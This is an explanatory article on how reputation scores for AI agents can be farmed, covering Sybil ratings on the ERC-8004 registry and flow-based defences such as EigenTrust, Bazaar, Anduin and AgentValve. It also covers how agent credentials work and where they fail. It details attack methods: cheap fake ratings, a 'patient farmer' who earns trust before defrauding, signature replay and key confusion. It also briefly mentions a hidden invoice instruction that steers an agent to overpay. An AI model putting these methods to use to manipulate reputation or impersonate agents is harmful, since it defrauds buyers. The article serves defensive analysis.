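Hardly any ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% declared neither a payment nor a completed task. To check whether reviewers on Base had paid for something without declaring it, Xiong and colleagues looked for the type of transfer used by x402, a system that lets software pay for individual web requests. Only 6.2% of the reviewers had ever sent such a transfer to anyone. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid in another way, so this doesn't show that their reviews were fake. But some reviews are hard to explain as customer feedback, because about 41% of the rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file when the study ended, so the registry gave customers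 no way to reach them.

Fake ratings were extremely cheap. The median agent needed only one more rating to pass 90, and the fee for posting one was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. At the Base price, a hundred fake ratings would cost 27 cents in fees. An agent's owner could build in an afternoon a record as flattering as the one Lensgarden's operator earned by shipping real lens caps for months.

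Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of a fake rating on Base with what agents there had earned. Among agents with at least one x402 payment that the researchers could attribute to them, median receipts were $0.70, or 259 times that cost. This is only a rough guide to the incentive for fraud, since past receipts don't show how much a future customer might lose, but most of these agents had handled very little money. The researchers did not investigate whether fake ratings had caused anyone a loss. The study therefore documents reputations that were easy to fabricate, and many that look fabricated, but no case like what happened with lensgarden in October.

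### How many reviewers were really Sybils?

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and the ledger shows who first supplied it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to its first funder and, where they could, to that funder's first funder. They grouped reviewers whose trails led to the same source, then merged groups on different blockchains that shared a funder. The flagged reviewers in the table are those this test linked to at least one other reviewer.

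A shared source of money is reasonable evidence of a shared owner, but honest strangers can have one too. Suppose forty people buy currency from the same exchange, withdraw it to new wallets and each write a fair review of tallybot. The rule would put all forty in one group. It would do the same to the customers of a company that funds their wallets. Xiong and colleagues excluded funders that were smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but they don't report excluding exchanges or give an error rate. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) describes the flagged reviewers as participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns". The test supports that description better than the claim in Xiong and colleagues' abstract that the reviewers "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior".

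Of the 770 reviews on Base that declared a payment, 713 came from flagged reviewers, almost exactly the same proportion as among reviews with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a declared payment gives readers no information, because nobody verifies it. Yet 669 reviews on Base cited a payment code that matched a real transfer. In all but one case, the money went into a single marketplace's escrow account, which holds a buyer's money until the job is done. The published figures fit two explanations. Farmers may have paid themselves through the marketplace to make their reviews look genuine, or the marketplace's real customers may have got their first funds from a common source, in which case the test flagged honest buyers.

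Some of the flagged activity also looks like something other than self-promotion. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder was behind 20 reviewer wallets that submitted 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the total there. Most of those ratings were 70 out of 100, which is low for someone trying to promote an agent. Among agents there that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones raised the median agent's average by 9.1 points. The wallets may have been part of an automated scoring service. Even if its ratings were honest, they could mislead anyone who treated the 20 wallets as independent reviewers.

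Ratings on Ethereum look more like typical fake praise. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median average by 11 points. Agents with a valid file and a listed service were the most affected. Of those with ratings, 81% had some from flagged reviewers. Customers would be most likely to hire these agents, so farmers would gain the most from promoting them.

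The clearest case of coordination comes from Base, where one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet posted ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the 80 then made no further transactions. Unrelated customers of an exchange can also share a funding source, but they would not behave like this. The main test excluded wallets funded by smart contracts, so it can miss coordinated reviewers as well as flag honest ones.

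The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, and "left with no ratings" means only that an agent had no ratings from unflagged reviewers. The findings about scale, missing evidence and cost don't depend on the Sybil test.

### What the designers say

The standard itself warns that unfiltered results are open to Sybil attacks, and the live summary function won't run without a list of reviewers. RNWY's *Why AI Agents Need Watchtowers* (2026), a post by a company that builds reputation tools, reports the proposers' reasoning. Marco De Rossi said the registry gives everyone the same data and leaves others to decide how to calculate reputation. Davide Crapis, head of AI at the Ethereum Foundation, expected independent "watchtowers" to test agents and publish the results as ratings. If an agent claimed to be the fastest at some task, a watchtower would hire it, time it and post the measurement.

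The first watchtower, run by a project called Agent0, checks weekly whether agents' listed addresses respond. A customer who counts only Agent0's ratings can ignore any number of fake reviews, so filtering works against Sybils. But the customer now depends on Agent0, which is the kind of trusted authority that Douceur thought large networks needed. A newcomer also has to learn which watchtowers are honest, which is the sort of question the registry was supposed to help answer. Passing a test also wouldn't show what an agent's owner intends.

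Crapis also compared the registry to product reviews, whose average should approach the truth over time if the product is good. That holds only if honest reviews eventually outweigh dishonest ones, which is hard to count on when a fake review costs a third of a cent and a single extreme rating can cancel 1,552 honest ones.

Another defence is that the field test covers only part of the design. The proposers intended customer ratings for low-stakes jobs, such as ordering a pizza, and validation for higher-stakes ones. Xiong and colleagues could not test validation because nobody had officially deployed it. Their results are evidence against using ratings alone, but they don't show how well the full system would work.

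Other companies have begun to build the filters that the proposers expected. Quicknode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* combines ratings, validation, reliability and resistance to Sybils into a score out of 100. Sybil resistance normally has a weight of 20%. Where the validation registry is missing, the formula spreads the validation weight over the other parts, which raises the Sybil share to about 23.5%. An agent with perfect marks for ratings and reliability but none for Sybil resistance would then still score 76. That is a high score for an agent whose praise may all come from one person, unless the ratings component also discounts suspicious reviewers.

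In *ERC-8004*, the standard's public discussion thread, one participant suggested treating a score as meaningful only if it has more than ten sources and more than 30% of its ratings come from different sources. This would guard against small samples and one wallet posting repeatedly, but it would do little against an owner with many wallets, because eleven ratings on Base cost about three cents.

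### Proposed repairs and later changes

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry itself use a single test to separate live agents from reserved names, and fix a unit and range for each tag. They propose replacing the plain average with a median or a trimmed average, which drops the most extreme ratings. A median is much harder to distort, because an attacker has to control about half the ratings to set it at will. They would also limit each reviewer's influence; one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

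Xiong and colleagues also want every rating to refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. If that is too demanding at first, the registry could report how many ratings have such evidence. RNWY reports that the standard's team had already considered requiring proof of payment but decided against it to avoid tying the registry to one payment system. Xiong and colleagues' proposal partly avoids this problem by also accepting confirmed tasks. They also want influencing a score to cost more as the stakes rise, for example through a deposit that a dishonest reviewer loses.

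Their last proposal is a built-in Sybil filter that limits the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder or the same verified identity. It would also extend the ban on rating oneself to wallets funded from the same source as the owner's. This would stop the easiest abuse, but it would also restrict reviewers whom the test wrongly links. The forty exchange customers who reviewed tallybot might count as one person, and if the bookkeeper had used the same exchange, they might not be able to rate tallybot at all. Xiong and colleagues did not build or test these changes, and they say future work should examine how such defences would affect new agents. They sent their findings to the Ethereum team and revised the paper after receiving comments, which they do not describe.

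The core rules had changed little by September, when Singh described the standard as a draft whose registry still accepted ratings from any account except those of the agent's owner and operators. The standard had spread to more than twenty blockchains, and Zhang, Luo and Kate put the number of registered agents above 550,000 by October. An agent's ratings don't carry over from one blockchain to another. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, Xiong and colleagues found essentially no correlation between the two averages. An agent can therefore whitewash a bad record by starting again on another blockchain. A proposal called *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would link an agent's identities across blockchains and keep penalties attached even after the owner removes a link.

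A later count suggests that ratings on Base have become more lopsided. TrustAgent's *Most ERC-8004 reputation is manufactured* reports 374,082 ratings there, three-quarters of them for a single agent and written by just 62 addresses. That share doesn't quite fit the earlier study. No agent had more than 1,552 ratings in May, so the other agents on Base must already have had at least 121,000 between them. The blockchain keeps even revoked ratings, so those would still be in the later total, and this agent could have received at most about two-thirds of it. TrustAgent may have counted differently or made a mistake, but even at two-thirds, most of the ratings on Base would be for one agent.

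## Can a reputation score be made expensive to farm?

The open registry was easy to manipulate partly because a fake customer's rating counted as much as a real one's. A site can avoid this by starting with parties a user already trusts and letting trust spread from them. An attacker can still open a thousand accounts, but those accounts have to share whatever trust honest users have passed to them. This can make a score expensive to fake, but it is much harder to make one expensive for someone who does honest work before committing fraud.

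### Starting from trusted accounts

The best-known early reputation score of this kind was designed for file-sharing networks, where people downloaded files from strangers' computers and some strangers deliberately supplied fakes. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed a score in which positive ratings from trusted computers count for more.

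Each computer, or peer, counts its good downloads from every other peer and subtracts the bad ones. It sets negative totals to zero and divides the rest by their sum, so that every peer has exactly one unit of trust to hand out. If c_ij is the share that peer i gives to peer j, then j's overall score is:

t_j = (1 − a)(c_1j t_1 + c_2j t_2 + …) + a p_j

Here p_j is above zero only for a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and a is the share of all trust that returns to them each round. The calculation repeats until the scores settle.

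Suppose an attacker's accounts praise only one another, and honest peers place a total trust of f in them each round. The attacker's accounts then settle at a combined score of f(1 − a)/a, regardless of how many there are. If a is 0.1, the combined score is 9f. The ring can therefore accumulate the trust it receives, but adding accounts only divides the same total among more of them. If a were zero, trust would flow into the ring and never leave, which is why Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers essential. Cheng and Friedman's impossibility theorem doesn't apply to EigenTrust, because the theorem covers only scores that treat all accounts alike and EigenTrust favours particular peers.

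In simulations where 40% of peers were malicious and gave one another high ratings, about 87% of downloads were fake without reputation scores and about 10% with them. Many of the remaining fakes came from honest peers' mistakes.

The attackers did better when some of their accounts behaved well. Kamvar and colleagues simulated "malicious spies" that supplied only good files, so downloaders had no reason to mark them down, but the spies gave all their trust to accounts that supplied fakes. By providing about 500 good files, the attackers got other peers to download around 5,000 fakes, twice as many as when each malicious account mixed good and bad files. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust does not deal with a peer that sends one virus for every 99 good files.

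### From friendships to payments

Later defences used friendships in social networks instead of download ratings. They assumed that an attacker can link fake accounts to one another at will but can persuade few real people to befriend them. A random walk along friendship links from a trusted person should therefore rarely reach the fake accounts. *SoK*, by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, surveys these defences and explains their connection to the theory of random walks.

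In *An Analysis of Social Network-based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Gummadi and Mislove (2010) found that, despite their apparent differences, these defenses all in effect detected the community around a trusted account. Attackers could do better by choosing carefully whom to befriend. An honest newcomer with few friends can also fall outside that community and be mistaken for a fake account.

Another approach is to accept that some accounts are fake and limit what they can do together. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues call this Sybil tolerance, as opposed to Sybil detection, in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*. Sybil tolerance suits marketplaces, where a site can set the limit in money.

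*Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove, 2011) describes a system for limiting fraud on sites like eBay, where one user had opened 260 accounts, fabricated praise and stolen more than $717,000. The system links two accounts when they complete a sale, and the strength of the link is the total value of their successful sales. Before a new sale, it calculates the *maximum flow* between buyer and seller, which is the most money that could pass between them through the network without any link carrying more than its strength. If the maximum flow is below the price, the system flags the sale. Otherwise it puts credit equal to the price on hold along the links between them until the buyer reports back. If the buyer reports fraud, the system removes that credit permanently. Fictitious sales between an attacker's own accounts don't help the attacker, because they don't strengthen any link to an honest user.

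Lensgarden's honest sales came to less than $1,200. If the site had blocked flagged sales, at most one of the twelve $900 camera orders could have gone through, because less than $300 of credit would have remained after it. The loss would have fallen from $10,800 to $900.

Under this guarantee, a user can't steal more than the value of their past honest trade. Someone with no honest trade can steal nothing, but a farmer who can sell $12,000 of real lens caps without losing money can then steal up to $12,000.

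### Rating an unfamiliar provider

Maximum flow can also rank providers that a buyer has never used. Suppose a buyer has paid provider P $10, and another customer has paid P $4 and provider Q $6. The route from the buyer to Q runs through P and the other customer, with links of $10, $4 and $6. Only $4 can pass along all three, so Q's flow rating for this buyer is $4.

Suppose an attacker owns Q and invents the other customer. The attacker gets the $6 payment to Q back, minus a small transaction fee. But the $4 payment goes to P, which belongs to someone else, so the attacker must spend $4 there to get a rating of $4, whether through one fake customer or forty who pay ten cents each. If the score counted Q's customers instead, the forty could each pay Q a cent, and the attacker would lose only the fees.

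The real cost may be below $4, since the attacker receives whatever P sells. If P sells computing time that the attacker needs anyway, the rating may cost nothing extra.

*Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes a simpler way to rate services from payments. Each payment counts as an endorsement, weighted by its size, its age and the payer's existing reputation, so 10,000 unknown wallets add nothing. But the formula averages over a service's payers instead of adding them up. A service with one reputable customer can therefore score as high as a service with fifty, and a farmer may need only one sale to a respected buyer. Shi and Joo report no test of the method.

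### Anduin's test on real payments

In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested flow ratings on payments that software had made through x402. They worked at Circle, a payments company that would benefit if agents adopted this kind of commerce, because most x402 payments use its digital dollar, USDC. Their data cover 66 million payments over 157 days, totaling $6.1 million, with a median payment of one cent.

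They compared three rules. In their example, a buyer has paid P $4. Of two other customers, one has paid P and Q $8 each, and the other has paid them $1 each.

- **Strict flow** rates Q at $4, because nothing can exceed the $4 that the buyer has spent at P.
- **Summed flow** calculates the flow through each customer separately and adds the results, which gives $4 + $1 = $5.
- **Pooled flow** multiplies the buyer's $4 link by the number of customers who connect P to Q. The resulting $8 is available to either customer, and the first can use all of it, so Q's rating is $8.

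The looser rules exist because strict flow often gives several providers the same top score. It produced ties for 78% of buyers.

To measure accuracy, Ramji and colleagues used 90 days of payments up to 21 June 2026 to rank an average of 381 unfamiliar providers for each buyer. They then checked whether the first new provider the buyer paid in the next 30 days had been ranked first. They could include only 813 of 136,646 buyers, mostly because the others made no further payments that month. To measure security, they calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to put a new provider at or near the top of all 813 lists.

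| Rating rule | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of customers who share a provider with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Amount those customers spent | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Strict flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Pooled flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

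Pooled flow's accuracy was 23.6% when Ramji and colleagues used the logarithm of each amount, which gives large payments less influence. It was 22.8% with ordinary dollar amounts plus fees, which they used to calculate the attack costs. Either way, it did about as well as the second rule in the table, a basic form of *collaborative filtering*, which recommends what similar customers have bought. But pooled flow was more resistant to attack. Taking first place cost 20% of the 813 buyers' combined spending of $41,331, compared with 0.9% for collaborative filtering.

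If a score counts all customers, an attacker would need 12.8 million fake payments to overtake the few providers that had enormous totals. Those totals are the only reason this rule looks the safest, since reaching the top 25 would cost less than it would under pooled flow.

The 20% figure is for an attack on every buyer at once, but a real attacker could be more selective. One buyer spent $12,612, nearly a third of the group's total. Taking first place on that buyer's list would cost $291 under pooled flow, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending.

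The costs also depend on who pays the transaction fees. Ramji and colleagues assumed an average fee of 1.7 cents. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied x402 on the blockchain Base, where the intermediaries that process payments cover the fees. They estimated that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments in their data for about $355,583 in fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. At that price, reaching first place by number of customers would cost about $33,000 instead of $217,539. The weighting behind Anduin's attack costs also adds the fee to each payment's value, so an attacker might earn credit for fees that an intermediary paid. Weighting payments by dollar amount alone would avoid this, and pooled flow was almost as accurate that way, at 22.5%.

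Some of the payments may not be real commerce. Ling and colleagues classed 21% of the payments on Base as fictitious because the money went from a wallet back to itself or round a closed loop of wallets. Another 64% took place within groups of linked wallets. Some of those groups may belong to platforms that fund their customers' agents, so the 64% is not a measure of fraud. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself, but this would not remove loops through several wallets. Some of the purchases that Anduin predicted correctly may therefore have been one operator's software paying itself.

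### The farmer who does good work

Ramji and colleagues prove that under any of their three rules, an attacker's rating can't exceed what the attacker has spent at other people's businesses. The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer has already paid, and that no honest customer has paid the provider the attacker is promoting. A patient farmer violates both assumptions by doing good work. Each honest customer who also uses P pays the farmer and raises the farmer's rating.

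A farmer who does good work can also cheaply promote a second, dishonest shop. Suppose the buyer has paid the farmer's first shop $10 for a good job. The farmer opens another shop, invents 100 customers, and has each customer pay each shop $10. The farmer gets the money back each time and can reuse it, so the only expense is 200 transaction fees, or $3.40 at 1.7 cents each. Summed and pooled flow would both rate the new shop at $1,000. Strict flow would rate it at $10, because a strict-flow rating can't exceed what the buyer has spent. The first shop plays the same part as EigenTrust's spies and keeps a clean record throughout. Pooled flow did best in the published attack tests, but it is much weaker than strict flow once a farmer has made one honest sale to the buyer.

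The accuracy test doesn't address this risk either. It measures how well we can predict whom a buyer will pay next, so predicting a popular provider would count as correct even if that provider was about to cheat everyone.

### Limiting the payment

With a rating, the buyer still has to decide how much money to risk. AgentValve, which Zhang, Luo and Kate published in October 2026, uses the network of trust to set that limit. It adapts Bazaar to a blockchain with no marketplace operator. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust, measured in money, connects the payer to the provider, and the system reserves that trust until the payer reports on the service. A good report releases the trust and adds a direct link worth the amount paid. A bad report destroys the reserved trust. A neutral report, or none before the deadline, releases the trust without adding a link. A new provider can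 obtain its first trust by paying a non-refundable fee equal to that trust.

At any moment, honest users can lose no more than the trust they have extended to the attacker's accounts. In a simulated attack with 10,000 fake identities, this limit stayed the same, while limits based on total praise grew 10,000-fold. The result follows from the design, so the test mainly shows that the software matches its designers' proof.

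A patient farmer can raise the limit by doing honest work. Suppose a new provider pays a $20 entry fee and does fifty $20 jobs well, each for a different customer. The provider has now earned $1,000 and has $1,020 of trust to exploit. Zhang, Luo and Kate state that their limit applies to the risk at one moment, not to total losses over time. They add that if customers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the system restores the trust and the provider can cheat again. Customers could easily miss a fraud when data is wrong in ways they wouldn't check.

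The limit can also obstruct honest trade. Zhang, Luo and Kate built a network of 1,055 participants from Ethereum transactions and sampled 100 possible payments. The network had too little trust to support 44 of them by any route, and at most 50 went through under the settings they tested. Nearly all payments succeeded in denser simulated networks, so a mature market might block fewer honest payments. Authorising a common payment on Ethereum cost about $0.04 to $0.21, which is reasonable for a $50 purchase but not for the one-cent payments typical of x402.

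Malicious buyers can also file false complaints. If payments can pass through up to six links, a buyer who pays honest providers $100 could destroy up to $500 of trust between honest users this way. The designers proved that the damage can't exceed this, but the buyer may also have received $100 worth of services.

### Proof, deposits, decay and tiers

Sites can raise the cost of farming without calculating flows, most simply by accepting feedback only from someone who can prove a transaction took place. This keeps out strangers who post ratings for a third of a cent, though the circular payments on Base show that a proven payment need not come from an independent customer. The requirement doesn't affect a patient farmer, whose customers are real.

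A deposit that the site keeps after misconduct is more promising, because nobody has to guess the seller's intentions. Lensgarden's operator would have had no reason to steal $10,800 if he were certain to lose a deposit of the same size. If the site caught only half of such frauds, the deposit would have to be $21,600, which is a lot to ask of someone who has sold less than $1,200 of lens caps. Post and colleagues let newcomers choose how much to deposit and give them trust of equal value, so a small seller can start with a small deposit. Somebody must still decide what counts as misconduct, and a false complaint could cost an honest seller the deposit. Deposits are also hard to use against backdoors in widely used software, where the damage could exceed any deposit a volunteer could afford.

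*Decay* means old credit gradually loses its value. Suppose a site gives sellers a dollar of credit for each dollar of honest sales, and a fifth of the total fades every month. A seller who completes $150 of sales a month can never have more than $750 of credit, however long they keep selling. This limits what a farmer can save up and makes a dormant account worth less. It also penalises honest people who stop for a while, since a seller who was ill for three months would lose about half their credit. Decay doesn't prevent a farmer who keeps working from cheating when their credit is at its peak.

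A rating can ignore old payments without becoming less accurate. Anduin ignores payments older than 90 days, and pooled flow did slightly better with a 30-day limit, ranking the right provider first for 24.7% of buyers instead of 22.8%. Counting the days on which a customer had paid a provider raised this to 25.5%. Attackers can't add days by spending more, but they can easily use software to make a small purchase every day.

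Slow promotion also makes newcomers wait. In Johnson's knowledge-base protocol, they have the smallest possible vote and can't review other agents' work, and their contributions go into a separate queue for closer checking. Agents with enough activity and a good enough score may review, and those with higher scores may file disputes. These tiers limit the harm a new account can do. But under the break-even model described earlier, the wait itself deters farmers only if the site is good at finding them in the meantime. Jia Tan, for example, contributed to XZ Utils for well over a year before publishing a release.

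Agents can farm promotion as well. In Johnson's protocol, an agent's score rises when its vote matches the final decision, so an agent could gain influence by guessing what the majority will say, without judging the work. Hiding the votes until all are in doesn't prevent this.

Lensgarden's sixty sales would have satisfied a proof-of-payment rule and earned promotion, and most of the credit would have been recent enough to survive moderate decay. These rules all measure the service an account has provided, and lensgarden provided good service. A deposit or a spending limit is more likely to work because, regardless of the operator's plans in September, it reduces what the operator could gain in October.

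### Who bears the cost

These rules are hardest on newcomers. Under Anduin, a buyer with no past purchases gets no ratings, and a new provider stays unrated until a customer with the right connections tries it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers could start from a curated list, but someone would have to maintain it. EigenTrust chooses a peer with a score of zero 10% of the time. An attacker with thousands of new identities could receive nearly all of those selections, so honest newcomers would hardly ever be picked.

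Evaluations can understate the burden on new users. When Post and colleagues simulated Bazaar on 90 days of eBay data, it wrongly flagged 1% to 5% of good sales, depending on the type of goods. But they simulated only users with at least five transactions. Someone making a first purchase has a maximum flow of zero to every seller, so Bazaar would flag the purchase unless a friend had vouched for the buyer or the buyer had left a deposit.

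Poorer users are also at a disadvantage when trust is measured in money. Customers can pass on no more trust than they have spent, so one who has spent $4,000 can pass on a thousand times as much as one who has spent $4. A provider with many poor customers may therefore rank below a provider with a few rich ones, even if both do equally good work. Using logarithms reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. Deposits have a similar effect, since a sum a company would barely notice may be more than an individual seller can afford.

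Payment-based ratings don't carry over directly to forums, where members don't pay each other. In the example with P and Q, the attacker had to give P $4 and could not get it back. On a forum, a fake account could connect the attacker to a respected member for free by upvoting both.

A forum can partly solve this by following votes only outward from each reader, first to the people that reader has upvoted and then to the people they have upvoted. Fake accounts are then useless until a real member upvotes one of them. But a fake account can earn that upvote with a helpful post, which a language model can write in seconds. Ramji and colleagues put a dollar figure on the cost of an attack for payments, but nobody can reliably do the same for this kind of attack or for the harm the account could do afterwards.

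Separate scores for separate subjects would make reputation somewhat harder to farm. *TrustFlow* (2026) proposes this for AI agents, so that praise for one kind of work counts less towards an agent's score for another. On a photography site, an account that had given good advice about film would then gain little trust as a seller of expensive cameras. Separate scores would help less on a parenting forum, where someone could earn trust by giving good advice about children's health and then spread false claims about vaccines.

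## What can an agent's credential prove, and what can it not?

A reputation score is useful only if a site knows whose score to look up. Many AI agents identify themselves to websites with a line of text that any other program can copy, so an impostor can benefit from another agent's reputation. An *agent credential* makes this harder. It is a digitally signed statement of facts about an agent, such as who operates it or what it may do.

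### Impostors in both directions

In one week of October 2026, software using the name of a popular consumer AI agent visited an online marketplace 414,210 times. Every visit went to the sign-in page and ended in an error, according to *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026). The visitors were attempting *credential stuffing*, or trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. They made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that the security company Cequence counted across five industries that week. Admitting every visitor that used the agent's name would have let the attackers in, while blocking the name would have shut out real customers' agents.

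A telecom company had the opposite problem. The day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, a new stream of automated traffic reached the company's website. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The software signed in to accounts, passed the extra security checks, read bills and put devices in shopping carts while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. A browser update exposed it, because the company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while this traffic switched almost completely in 48 hours. That suggests one operator was updating a fleet of browsers. More than 270,000 of the traffic's transactions looked automated but not malicious, and the company let the traffic continue under monitoring.

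Both cases come from Cequence, which has a commercial interest in them, and two cases can't show how common impersonation is. Pogorelec reports the company's advice to judge visitors by what they do and ignore the names they give. In a June post about an earlier case, Cequence (2026) credited the detection to one of its own products, which analyses behaviour. The advice is still sound for the marketplace, because a visitor that only makes failed sign-in attempts is a nuisance whatever name it gives, but good behaviour doesn't show whose agent a visitor is.

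### Five claims

Suppose tallybot, the bookkeeper's invoice agent, arrives at a supplier's website. A credential could support five different claims about it.

| Claim | What the supplier could conclude | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| It is the same agent as before | The visitor has a key that belongs to the tallybot it dealt with last month | Signed web requests |
| A particular company operates it | The bookkeeper's firm vouches for that key | Signed requests from a known domain, or an identity check |
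| A user authorised it | The bookkeeper agreed to this errand | Delegation tokens and signed payment approvals |
| It may do only certain things | It may pay invoices of up to $500 | Limits written into a delegation token |
| It runs particular software | It uses the model and code on its record | Agent IDs, and experimental methods that tie an identity to code |

A credential can prove one claim without proving others. For example, a company can show that its agent sent a request without showing that any customer asked for it, and a customer's approval doesn't show which model will do the work.

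### One signed request

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how software can sign its requests to websites. It is a draft standard from the Web Bot Auth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. An agent's operator creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. The agent signs its requests with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check the signatures but not to forge them.

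If tallybot wants a list of invoices from the supplier, the exchange goes like this:

1. Tallybot writes an ordinary request and signs part of it. The signed part has to cover the supplier's web address, the address where tallybot's operator publishes its keys, the signature's start and expiry times, and a code that identifies the right key.
2. The supplier's site fetches the public keys from a fixed location on the operator's domain, unless it already has a recent copy.
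3. The site finds the key that matches the code and checks the signature. The result is "verified" if the signature fits, "invalid" if it doesn't, and "unverified" if the site couldn't get the key. A failed download is not evidence of dishonesty.
4. The site applies its own policy. It might let tallybot make more requests than an unknown visitor, ask it to log in or turn it away.

The site also has to check that the key came from the address named in the request. Suppose a fraudster publishes a key on another domain and visits once, so the site stores that key. The fraudster then sends a request that names tallybot's domain but is signed with the fraudster's own key. If the site searches its stored keys by code alone, it will accept the signature and attribute the visit to tallybot. The bookkeeper could not detect this, because the site would never contact her domain.

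According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature shows that someone who holds a key published at a certain address signed part of the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon one address and start again at another. They don't try to prevent this whitewashing, because their draft is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

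A signature therefore supports the first claim well but the second only partly. If the supplier already knows that a domain belongs to the bookkeeper's firm, a key published there is good evidence that the firm stands behind the agent. But a lookalike domain registered yesterday would pass the same technical check.

The company that provides an agent will often hold the agent's key. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people, since sites could use such keys to track them. If a provider with a million customers signs every request with the same key, the signature identifies the provider but doesn't distinguish an honest customer's agent from a reputation farmer's.

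Someone who observes a signature may also be able to reuse it. If the signature covers only the compulsory parts, it remains valid for any other request to the same site until it expires. The observer could take a signature that tallybot made to read a list of invoices and use it to order 500 chairs as tallybot. An agent can prevent this by also signing the type of request, the page and the contents. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, wrote to an IETF mailing list that the method might still not be secure enough for this purpose, and proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it. The September 2026 draft doesn't require this.

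Signatures could have helped in both of Cequence's cases, but only if the real agents had cooperated. If the marketplace had known that the popular agent signed every request, it could have ignored the agent's name on unsigned ones. Otherwise, a missing signature is uninformative, because most web requests are unsigned. The agent at the telecom company may have had an innocent reason to look like a browser. Meunier and Major note that an agent running a real browser may want to present itself as one so that pages display properly. With a signature, it could do that and still identify itself.

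### From a user to an agent

The Web Bot Auth draft leaves delegation, the third claim, to other standards. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose building it from login systems that websites already use, such as OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth 2.0 lets a person allow one service to use data held by another, as when a calendar app reads flight bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds information about who has logged in. A provider such as Google checks the login and issues a *token*, a signed piece of data that other services can verify.

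In this scheme, the bookkeeper logs in to her provider and receives an ID token that identifies her. She then registers tallybot with the provider. A second token identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limitations. Finally, she signs a *delegation token*, which refers to the other two and states what tallybot may do and when that permission expires.

When tallybot asks her bank to pay a $480 invoice, it presents these tokens. The bank confirms that the two ID tokens are genuine and that the delegation token is signed by her and still valid. It then checks the payment against the $500 limit she set, and pays. A request for $5,000 would fail the limit check, even if a hidden instruction in an invoice had caused tallybot to make it.

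The limits have to be precise for this to work. The bookkeeper might prefer to write "pay the usual suppliers, but nothing sensitive", but two AI systems could interpret that differently. South and colleagues recommend machine-readable rules about which accounts, files and websites an agent may use. A language model could draft these rules from her plain instructions for her to approve. South and colleagues acknowledge that the model may translate her wishes wrongly, that she may not notice, and that people who are asked for approval too often start giving it without reading the requests. Enforcing the rules may also depend on an outside service, such as the bank.

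Even precise limits can fail if an agent does several things at once. Suppose the bookkeeper allows tallybot to spend $500 in total, and it submits two $300 payments at the same moment. If the bank checks each payment against the full $500, both go through. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that would set aside the first $300 before issuing a single-use permission, so the second payment would fail. An agent can also cause harm by combining actions that are harmless separately. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such designs, describes one that keeps a history of each session to reject forbidden combinations. Other designs use cryptography to ensure that an agent can't give a helper more authority than it has itself.

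Delegation through a login provider also reduces privacy, because the provider can see which services each agent uses. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials as an alternative. With these, the agent presents signed statements directly to a service and reveals only the facts that service needs. Existing software supports verifiable credentials less well, especially for renewing or cancelling them, so the researchers expect many systems to combine the two approaches.

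A signed delegation could also help in a legal dispute. Courts can hold a principal responsible for an agent's unauthorized act if a reasonable outsider would have thought the agent had permission. South and colleagues point out that a verifiable delegation lets the outsider check the agent's permissions instead of relying on appearances.

### IDs that describe an agent

A bank may also want to know what kind of system it is dealing with. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as a description of the system, safety certificates or past incidents.

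In one example, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent creates several helpers to make them. Each helper's ID links back to the agent that created it. When victims complain, the phone company gives the IDs to the police, who can then trace the calls to one user. The scammer could avoid this by running agents that don't issue IDs, unless the phone company requires an ID before it connects a call.

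A site can trust an ID only if nobody has altered it in transit, the claimed issuer issued it, it belongs to the agent presenting it, and the issuer is trustworthy. Chan and colleagues explain how existing cryptography could support the first three conditions, but they leave the fourth aside and treat the accuracy of the ID's information as a separate problem. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system, so a genuine ID could have directed readers to outdated information.

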